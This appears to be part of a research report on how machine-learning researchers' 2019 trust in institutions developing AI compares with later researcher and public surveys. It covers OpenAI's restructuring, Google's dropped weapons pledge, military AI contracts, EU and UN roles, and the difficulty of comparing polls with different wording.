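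| Technology companies' control or behavior | 2.1% |
| The AI research ecosystem | 0.9% |

Concentration of power, profit-driven development and technology companies together account for at most 9.2% of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one of these categories. One answer in the research category was "Leading edge of research is not in universities". The low percentage is not evidence that researchers trust companies, because a researcher who had no trust in them could still have worried more about criminals or false information.

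Similar shares of academics (47%) and industry researchers (43%) thought that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. This contrasts with the wide gap in Pew's survey, though two groups can agree on a rule and still differ over whether companies will behave well without it.

Researchers were also much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare and education. That fits the low trust in militaries in 2019. But this finding is only about spending priorities, and someone who trusted the armed forces could still prefer to fund AI in healthcare.

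### Different people responded

The later surveys had lower response rates than the 2019 survey, which makes comparisons over time harder.

| Survey | Dates | People emailed | People who responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | About 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | 8,000 | 118 | 1.5% |
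| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 | 7.6% |

The 7.6% rate for the University College London survey includes everyone who started it. Only 5,318 people finished, or 5.3% of those contacted, and O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed 4,260 of them. They also invited a broader group than the 2019 team had, made up of people who had written AI-related preprints, including scientists who used AI in other fields and social scientists who studied it.

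A low response rate allows for more bias in a sample, though it does not prove that the sample is biased. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put "Societal-Scale AI Risks" in the subject line of their invitation, so people knew the topic before they decided whether to take part. Researchers who worry about global risks may have been more likely to reply, and they may also be more likely to favor treaties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could contain too many especially concerned or especially unconcerned experts.

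Different response rates would make the results hard to compare even if a later survey used the 2019 wording. If 17% of researchers answered the first survey and 2% the second, a fall in reported trust could mean that researchers' views had changed or that only the more worried ones had replied. A repeat survey would need to check who did not respond, as the 2019 survey did, and ideally ask them a few questions about their opinions as well as their backgrounds.

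O'Donovan and colleagues summarize two more surveys, but both concern the technology more than the institutions controlling it. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In the other, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. They also examined whether political ideology and deference to scientific authority were linked to these views. A future survey that included those measures alongside the 2019 question could help explain differences in trust.

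No known survey conducted in 2025 or 2026 asked AI researchers about their trust in institutions, although a small or very recent one could exist. It is therefore unknown whether their trust has changed over the past two years.

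## Are the institutions rated in 2019 still the same?

Several of the institutions have changed a lot since 2019. OpenAI has a new legal structure, Google has merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and dropped a pledge not to build weapons, and Facebook's parent company has a new name. A member state has left the European Union, which now has more powers over AI. The 2019 scores reflect trust in these institutions before those changes.

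Respondents rate a name on a questionnaire and supply the rest from what they know. If the organization behind the name changes, its average rating can change even when every respondent judges by the same standards as before. Write T(body, standards) for the average rating of a body judged by a given set of standards. The difference between a 2026 score and a 2019 score is then

T(2026 body, 2026 standards) − T(2019 body, 2019 standards)
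= [T(2026 body, 2026 standards) − T(2019 body, 2026 standards)]
+ [T(2019 body, 2026 standards) − T(2019 body, 2019 standards)]

Researchers' trust in an institution can change because the institution has changed or because their standards have. A repeat of the 2019 survey would measure only the combined effect, because it would not ask anyone to judge the 2019 institution by today's standards.

The 2019 question was about institutions' intentions and took their influence over AI as given. In theory, an institution that has only become more powerful should therefore keep its score. New owners, purposes or promises should matter more, because they bear directly on its intentions.

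### OpenAI

When researchers rated OpenAI in autumn 2019, it had been a "capped-profit" company for six months. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the original nonprofit would own anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company had about 100 employees.

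The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It reinstated him within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed its plan after she and California's attorney general pressed it to. The new structure took effect in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the current arrangement, which the next table compares with the one researchers rated.

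| | Autumn 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Capped-profit partnership | Public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission |
| Control | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |

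The Foundation therefore chooses the whole board while owning about a quarter of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. On safety and security questions, Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also keeps the nonprofit in control.

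It is less clear how independent that control is in practice. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was also to sit on the company's board, and a second Foundation director was due to leave the company's board within a year. Of the nonprofit's directors in March 2019, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo are on OpenAI's current list of directors.

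Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in court that the company had violated its nonprofit origins. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its original promises.

OpenAI could change again. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion. Three months later, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, as *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports. A tax filing valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted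 in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The 2019 score of 1.50 measures trust in OpenAI when it was a small company with capped investor profits, controlled by a nonprofit. The nonprofit still has legal control, but the company is no longer small and the profit cap is gone. Researchers who trusted OpenAI because of its nonprofit board would still have some reason to, but the cap is no longer a reason. The survey did not collect respondents' reasons, so nobody can adjust the old score for these changes.

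### Google and DeepMind

In 2019 DeepMind and Google were separate companies owned by Alphabet, and researchers rated them separately. In April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind and the Brain team, Google's other main AI research group, would merge under that name.

The merged Google DeepMind has no 2019 score. Google and DeepMind scored almost the same, 1.35 and 1.37, but using their average as a baseline may hide differences between groups. Researchers educated in Europe gave DeepMind 1.47 and Google 1.12, while those educated in Asia gave DeepMind 1.31 and Google 1.61. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance. If the gaps are real, a combined baseline would depend on who was in the sample and on which of the two companies respondents had in mind when they read "Google DeepMind".

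The change in Google's weapons policy is clearer, because the policy was a public promise. Google published its *AI Principles* after employees protested over Project Maven in 2018. The earlier version listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This pledge was in force when researchers rated Google in 2019, but Fortune (2025) reported that Google removed it in February 2025.

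The revised text of Google's *AI Principles* has no list of excluded applications. It commits the company to "appropriate human oversight" and to aligning its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. ConductAtlas, a website that archives company policies, recorded the same commitment on 24 September 2026.

Google has also agreed to put its AI on classified US military networks. It announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The old pledge might not have ruled this out, because it covered weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people, and a general-purpose model on a military network could be used for logistics or paperwork. But the pledge would have given Google's employees a published rule to cite if the military had wanted to use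 the model in a weapon.

Sofia Liguori, the engineer in Biddle's report, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In the 2019 survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, a narrower category than the contracts she opposed. The contracts mattered enough to her that she resigned from DeepMind, but one resignation does not show how researchers in general would now rate the company.

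A made-up example shows how much a rating could change when an institution keeps its name but changes its policy. Suppose 40% of the people who rated Google in 2019 gave it one point more than they would have without the weapons pledge. If all the raters scored Google again by the same standards, knowing it had dropped the pledge, its score would fall from 1.35 to 0.95. If none of them had heard about the change, it would stay at 1.35. The actual share of raters influenced by the pledge is unknown and could be close to zero.

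### Facebook

Facebook, Inc. renamed itself Meta Platforms in October 2021 but kept "Facebook" as the name of its social network. The change did not alter who controlled the company, and Mark Zuckerberg still runs it.

Facebook's change of name to Meta creates a problem for anyone writing a questionnaire. Someone who sees "Facebook" today may think only of the social network, which was one of several products the company had in 2019. Someone who sees "Meta" may think more of the company's AI models and headsets and less of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Either name could therefore produce a score that isn't comparable with the 0.58 from 2019.

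A survey could measure the effect of the name by showing half the raters "Meta" and the other half "Facebook (now Meta)". With 104 ratings in all, as in 2019, each half's mean rating would have a standard error of about 0.085, and the difference between the two means would have one of about 0.12. The test would therefore detect only an effect of about 0.24 points or more.

### The US military and government

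The Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense the War Department. On 1 May 2026, the department announced that eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department also reported that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its own AI platform in five months.

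Respondents in 2019 had to imagine a military in a position to shape advanced AI, whereas today they could judge one that uses AI every day. The score of 0.73 from US-based researchers may therefore reflect general attitudes to armed force more than a new score would.

The agreements also make the companies' scores harder to separate from the military's. In 2019, a researcher who distrusted the US military could credit Google for leaving Project Maven, but the same researcher might now rate Google lower for supplying the military. The firms' relationship with the armed forces has changed since those scores were given, even where little else about the firms has changed.

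The civilian government has also taken on a more formal role. In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI).

The US government also uses the industry's products. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and other companies have agreements with the War Department. A single rating of "the US government" would combine trust in it as an overseer with trust in it as a customer, and a researcher might trust it more in one role than in the other.

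Respondents may also rate a government by its current leader. Donald Trump was president during the 2019 survey and is president again after Joe Biden's term, so respondents now would at least be rating the US government under the same president.

### The EU, the UN and the idea of a CERN for AI

The United Kingdom was still a member of the EU when researchers answered the survey in 2019, and left on 31 January 2020. Zhang and colleagues meant "the European Union" to include institutions within it, such as universities, so the item could have covered Oxford and Cambridge then but could not now.

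The EU has also become a regulator of AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, the Act placed duties from August 2025 on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It also let the European Commission fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give respondents something specific to judge, although the powers alone should not affect a rating of the EU's intentions. Someone who thinks the Act protects the public could raise their rating, and someone who thinks it mainly burdens small companies could lower it.

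Since 2019, the UN has taken on new roles in AI governance but gained no power over companies. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental discussion of AI governance, neither of which can make binding rules. In a new survey, researchers' trust in the UN might partly reflect their opinions of the panel, which would make the UN's rating more like a rating of the scientific organizations that researchers trusted most in 2019.

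No intergovernmental AI research organization on CERN's model appears to exist yet. In November 2025, the European Commission launched a pilot called RAISE to pool computing power, data and researchers. Supporters of RAISE have compared it to CERN, but it is an EU program, whereas CERN is a laboratory that member states set up by treaty. The score of 2.08 is still for a hypothetical organization, though respondents who know of RAISE might rate that program instead if asked today.

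### Who is missing from the list?

The most obvious omission from the 2019 survey is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. O'Brien quotes an analyst who thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. Ratings of OpenAI or Google cannot substitute for a rating of Anthropic, whose relations with the US military also differ from those of its competitors. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the War Department left Anthropic out of the May agreements because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use.

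The eight companies in those agreements include Nvidia, SpaceX, Oracle and the startup Reflection, none of which was on the 2019 list. The list had three Chinese companies but not newer Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Government bodies that test AI models are also missing from the 2019 list. The United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States created its own institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Researchers might trust a technical testing body more or less than the government it belongs to, but the old items about national governments don't measure that difference.

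A new survey would need to keep the original names for comparison and add these bodies, along with university researchers, whom the 2018 public survey included. It should ask about the US government separately as overseer and as customer. Where an institution's name has changed, the survey should randomly vary the wording, as in the Meta example.

To estimate how much a change in structure matters, the survey could also describe OpenAI's 2019 structure to some respondents and its current structure to others, without naming the company. The difference in ratings would show the effect of the change in structure by today's standards, which is part of the first bracket in the formula above. It would not include the effect of OpenAI's reputation and size.

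A longer list of actors would make each score less precise unless more people answered. The 434 respondents in 2019 gave an average of about 109 ratings per actor. With 30 actors instead of 21, the same number of respondents would give about 76 ratings each, and a typical standard error would rise from 0.07 to about 0.084. Keeping the original precision would take about 620 respondents.

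## How has public trust changed since 2018?

Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI fell slightly between August 2024 and February 2026, while their confidence in companies stayed the same. These are the clearest trends available. No known survey has repeated the questions from the 2018 public survey, so the change since 2018 is unknown.

### Confidence in government and companies, 2024 to 2026

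Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults the same two questions on both dates, one about their confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively and the other about their confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The first survey had 5,410 respondents and the second had 5,119.

| Answer | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
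| A great deal | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 5% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Some | 22% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| None | 21% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Little or none (total) | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |

The share with little or no confidence in the government rose by 5 points. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.6 points, and the 2024 survey, with a similar sample size, should have had about the same. The margin for the difference is therefore about

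√(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.3 points

so the rise is probably real. The growth was all among people with no confidence at all. Some of them may have been unsure in 2024, because the "not sure" share fell by 2 points. Among people who gave an opinion, low confidence rose from about 69% to 72%, a smaller change that is only just larger than the margin of error.

The changes within each party were much larger than the overall change. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that Republicans and Democrats had moved in opposite directions. Each group includes independents who lean toward that party.

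| Little or no confidence in government | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, and both times supporters of the president's party were more confident. Respondents therefore seem to have judged the administration as well as the institution. But the change of president does not fully explain the overall rise in low confidence. The share with low confidence rose from 54% to 61% among supporters of the president's party and from 70% to 74% among supporters of the other party. Two surveys can't show whether Trump's AI policies, growing worry about AI or a wider loss of faith in government caused the rise.

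Views of companies also split by party. Democrats and Republicans did not differ meaningfully in 2024, but 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in companies by 2026. The overall share stayed at 59%, so Democrats probably lost confidence while Republicans gained it.

The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI also rose over these 18 months, from 40% to 48%, but overall confidence in companies did not rise.

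### Other repeated surveys

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a shorter period, with two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March 2026 and 68% in June and July. Trump was president during both surveys, so a change of administration cannot have affected the comparison.

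Most of the respondents, 1,241 people, took part in both surveys. The center could therefore calculate the change in two ways:

- Comparing the two full samples gives a rise of 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.2.
- Comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1.

The second interval is narrower because each person's answers tend to be similar over time, which removes some of the noise. Both intervals include zero, so there may have been no change. The question also measures trust only indirectly.

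Outside the United States, the longest survey series comes from two Australian universities and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The series began in Australia in 2020 and added four countries in 2021, according to University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023). University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2024 in 17 countries. The share who thought AI needed regulation was 71% in both years, and the average rating of existing laws and safeguards did not change.

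In Germany, contrary to this average, the share of people who considered existing regulation adequate fell from 41% to 31%. Across the 17 countries, 80% of people said they would trust an AI system if the organization using it had safeguards such as human oversight and monitoring for accuracy, up from 72%. These results suggest that people came to care more about safeguards, but do not measure trust in particular institutions.

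Fathom's *AI Governance* also reports little change. Fathom, an AI policy organization, surveyed Americans in 2024 and again in fall 2025. The first survey found little confidence in either government or industry to set limits on AI, and the second found that confidence in traditional institutions had not improved.

### Why single polls cannot show a trend

Several organizations have each polled Americans once about the government and AI, and their results differ by more than the change between 2024 and 2026. In spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). At about the same time, the polling company Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's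 institute for human-centered AI.

Anthropic (2026) found a still lower figure, with 20% of respondents saying they trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The company sponsored the survey, which YouGov carried out among 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025.

The next table lists these results alongside those from the 2018 public survey and the two surveys from 2024 and 2026. For the two later surveys, "some" confidence counts as a favorable answer.

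| Date | Source | What respondents rated | Favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe | Confidence to manage AI in the public's best interests | 27% |
| August 2024 | Pew Research Center | Confidence to regulate AI effectively | 29% |
| Spring 2025 | Pew Research Center | Trust to regulate AI effectively | 44% |
| March–April 2025 | Ipsos | Trust to regulate AI responsibly | 31% |
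| November–December 2025 | Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about AI | 20% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Confidence to regulate AI effectively | 25% |

Only the August 2024 and February 2026 rows form a trend. Trust appears to rise sharply from 2018 to spring 2025 but fall from 2018 to late 2025. These comparisons mean little because the surveys used different questions, answer scales and samples.

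Even the two most similar questions are hard to compare because their answer options differ. In 2018, the second-highest option was "a fair amount" of confidence, while the later surveys used "quite a bit" and "some". If "some" is equivalent to "a fair amount", favorable opinion barely changed, going from 27% in 2018 to 29% in 2024 and 25% in 2026. If "some" is weaker, the later figures could be as low as 7% and 5%, which would mean confidence had fallen sharply.

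### The United States and other countries

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey covered 25 countries and asked about the European Union, the United States and China. The international figures below are medians, so half the countries had a higher share and half a lower one. The figures for people's own countries come from the same survey, which *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) also reports on.

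| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Median, trust | Median, do not trust | US adults, trust | US adults, do not trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

Machine learning researchers put the three in the same order in 2019, though they rated intentions rather than effectiveness. For example, someone could think the Chinese government would regulate AI very effectively but in ways that are bad for the public.

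Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country. The gap was much larger among researchers with an American background in 2019. Those educated in North America gave the EU 1.68, while those educated in the United States gave the US government 1.08. The 2018 public survey did not ask about the EU, so it is unknown whether the American public's trust in the EU has changed.

People who viewed a government or bloc favorably were much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. Poushter and colleagues also found that supporters of the governing party were usually more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. This was true in the United States, where 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country a few months after Trump returned to office.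 The reversal between the parties had therefore probably happened by spring 2025.

In 19 of the 25 countries, better-educated adults were also more likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In the United Kingdom, for example, 67% of people with education beyond secondary school trusted it, compared with 49% of those without. Education may therefore explain part of researchers' high trust in international bodies.

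The United States stands out more in the Ipsos survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. In that survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. But Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were nearly as low, and the survey did not include Greece, which came last in the 25-country survey with 22% trusting their own country. Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI is clearly below average, but whether it is the lowest depends on which countries are surveyed and how the question is worded.

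### Which institutions does the public trust most?

Universities and research institutions were the most trusted of five kinds of organization in a 2025 report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. University researchers had also come first among Americans in 2018, tied with the military. For the 2025 report, more than 48,000 people in 47 countries were surveyed, starting in November 2024. They said how much confidence they had in each kind of organization "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public", which is close to the 2018 wording. The results below are for countries with advanced economies.

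| Organization | Low confidence | Moderate confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Healthcare institutions | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| Big technology companies | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Commercial organizations | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| National government | 42% | 32% | 26% |

A smaller share of respondents had at least moderate confidence in governments than in any other type of institution, but a larger share had high confidence in governments than in commercial organizations. Opinions of governments were more divided than opinions of commercial organizations.

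People in emerging economies had more confidence in every kind of organization than people in advanced economies, especially in big technology companies. 84% of people in emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in these companies, compared with 64% in advanced economies. Some of this difference may come from the samples, since Stanford HAI notes that online surveys can overrepresent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies. However, the original study found that differences between countries remained after it controlled for age and education.

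In the late 2025 poll that Anthropic sponsored, experts also ranked highest among the institutions Americans trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The survey's sampling error is small, at 0.6 points for the whole country, but the sponsor's interests matter. Anthropic is an AI company, and it used the results to draw attention to its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety tests. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, but it chose the questions, and a result in which independent experts lead fits its proposals well.

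Companies did worse than the government in this poll but slightly better in most of the others. Americans rated "tech companies" above the federal government in 2018, and in February 2026 fewer lacked confidence in companies than in the government. The difference may come from this poll's question, because letting AI companies make decisions about AI means letting them regulate themselves. A person could trust Microsoft to build a safe product and still not want it to decide what counts as safe. Respondents may also think of different firms when they read "AI companies" rather than "tech companies".

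In the same poll, only 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating it.

### Do Americans now prefer international oversight?

Two recent studies seem to conflict with the low score of 1.06 that Americans gave the United Nations in 2018. One is a survey of 2,000 US adults that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, conducted in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that respondents preferred multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business.

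The survey asked whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They had to pick one answer:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, which is plausible because the list had no "I don't know" option. But it is also the natural answer for someone who distrusts every institution on the list, and the survey data don't distinguish between the two groups.

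More than half of the respondents who did not choose "none of the above" picked one of the two kinds of partnership. If, for example, 30% of all respondents had chosen "none of the above", the two partnerships together could have had the support of only slightly more than 35%. A public-private partnership could also be entirely American, so the result does not show that most Americans want international oversight.

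Support for a multinational partnership was stronger among people who cared more about monitoring AI. In a regression that also controlled for age, income, sex and views on competition with China, each extra point of importance on the scale from 0 to 10 multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by

e^0.208 ≈ 1.23

Five extra points would multiply the odds by about 2.8. People who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

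Many respondents evidently wanted both cooperation and American leadership. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

The other study was an experiment in seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in December 2025. Each proposal had three features, which varied at random:

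- whether it put safety or innovation first
- whether government or technology firms were in charge
- whether it was national or international

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

Across all seven countries, people preferred safety, government authority and international rules. Safety mattered most, with people choosing safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They chose international proposals only about 3 percentage points more often than national ones. That gap understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair were often both national or both international. If the features varied independently and each version was equally common, a 3-point gap means people chose the international proposal about 53%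 of the time when the two differed.

The overall preference for international over national regulation came from respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and the 2,012 US respondents showed no clear preference between the two. US respondents did prefer government authority to self-regulation by technology firms.

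Neither study contradicts the 2018 UN score. Respondents in 2018 rated named institutions separately, while respondents in these studies chose between unnamed arrangements. An American with little confidence in the UN and none in the federal government could rate both low and still choose an international body over a national one. The public as a whole rated the UN and the federal government almost equally in 2018. International and national bodies also tied in the poll sponsored by Anthropic, at 20% each, which fits the American result in the experiment.

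The wording may also matter, since "the United Nations" can bring to mind vetoes and long debates, while a "multinational partnership" could mean a group of American allies. The 2018 survey only weakly supports this idea, because the general category "international organizations" scored 1.10, barely more than the UN.

In other surveys, support for international oversight depends on the alternatives. Fathom found that Americans preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence to full US control of the country's own AI development by 49% to 41%. Opinion was more divided when the list of options was longer. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found no consensus among 1,000 US adults in August 2026 about who should monitor AI safety. For instance, 18% supported an industry coalition, and 11% supported an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress.

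### Which gaps with researchers remain?

Researchers and the American public still seem to have similar views of the US government and American companies. The best evidence is the 2024 survey described by McClain and colleagues, in which both groups answered the same questions within a few months of each other. Among experts, 55% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 59% of the public. The gap was wider for the government, at 53% of experts and 62% of the public.

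If answers roughly follow a bell curve, the 9-point gap on the government is about 0.2 points on the scale from 0 to 3. In the comparison of the 2018 and 2019 surveys, the gap was 0.06 in the same direction, with an interval that extended to 0.29. The two results are compatible, so there is no good evidence that the gap has widened. The public has since lost some confidence in the government, but no known survey of experts has repeated the question.

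Machine learning researchers probably still trust scientific bodies more than the public does. At least 56% of researchers had a fair amount of trust or more in scientific organizations in 2019, while 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI in late 2025. The questions differ too much to measure the gap. Scientists or experts were among the most trusted in both surveys, so the two groups may differ more in how much they trust scientists and experts than in whom they trust most.

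The gap in trust between the public and researchers is most likely to have narrowed for international bodies, though the evidence is weak. In 2018, Americans had less confidence in the UN than in technology companies. But in the October 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters, like researchers, chose international arrangements over companies. The late 2025 poll also put international bodies slightly ahead of AI companies. These results could mean that the public now trusts international bodies more, but they could equally mean that it trusts companies less, in which case the gap with researchers over the UN would be as wide as before.

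In 2018 and 2019, the public and researchers differed most over the US military, which the public trusted far more. It is unknown whether this gap remains, because no known survey since then has measured how much Americans trust the military with AI. The military was not among the organizations in the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG or the options offered by Sargent and colleagues.

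Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should regulate military AI, and found a stronger preference for international rules there than for AI in policing or the workplace. Their question does not measure trust in the armed forces. Polls on general confidence in the military are not a good substitute, because in 2018 Americans had much less confidence in the military's work on AI than in the military as a whole.

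Repeating the 2018 question about the military would be fairly cheap. The original score had a standard error of about 0.04, so a new survey with the same number of ratings, roughly 700, could detect a change of about 0.11 points. The gap between the public and US-based researchers is much larger, at 0.83 points.

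## Does researchers' trust show which institutions should govern AI?

Researchers' trust only partly shows which institutions should govern AI. The 2019 ratings give some evidence about institutions' intentions and suggest which ones researchers would be willing to work with. The survey did not measure what an institution can do or who gave it the right to decide, and who should govern AI depends on these too.

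### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or institution that someone might trust. The two can come apart, since people sometimes trust frauds and distrust honest officials. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They divide trustworthiness into three parts:

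- ability, the skills that give a party influence in a particular domain
- benevolence, the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit
- integrity, adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable

Mayer and colleagues argue that each part can vary independently and that doubt about any one can undermine trust. They wrote about relationships inside organizations, such as an employee's trust in a manager, but the same distinctions help interpret a rating of trust in the United Nations.

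The 2019 question combined all three parts in one number. Respondents had to assume that each organization was powerful, but not that it had the skill to use that power well. The question gave no guidance on how to rate, for example, a powerful UN that meant well but made bad decisions.

For example, suppose a respondent rates two invented institutions by scoring each of the three parts from 0 to 3 and using the lowest score as the overall rating.

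| | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Institution B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both receive "not too much trust", but more money and better staff would improve A and make B more dangerous. Survey designers could tell them apart by asking about each part separately, which would take three questions per institution instead of one.

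People also differ in their general willingness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity. Because of random assignment, these differences should have little effect on the order of the scores. They do affect how high or low the scores are, so no particular score can show that an institution deserves power.

### Why the ratings deserve some weight

Researchers know what AI systems can do and how they fail, and many have worked for the companies they rated. Institutions also need to recruit researchers, so researchers' trust matters whether or not their opinions are correct.

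The history of expert influence gives another reason. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on epistemic communities, defines one as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with problems in their field. Governments turn to these communities when they don't understand a process well enough to predict the results of their own choices. If members gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their views can shape policy for a long time.

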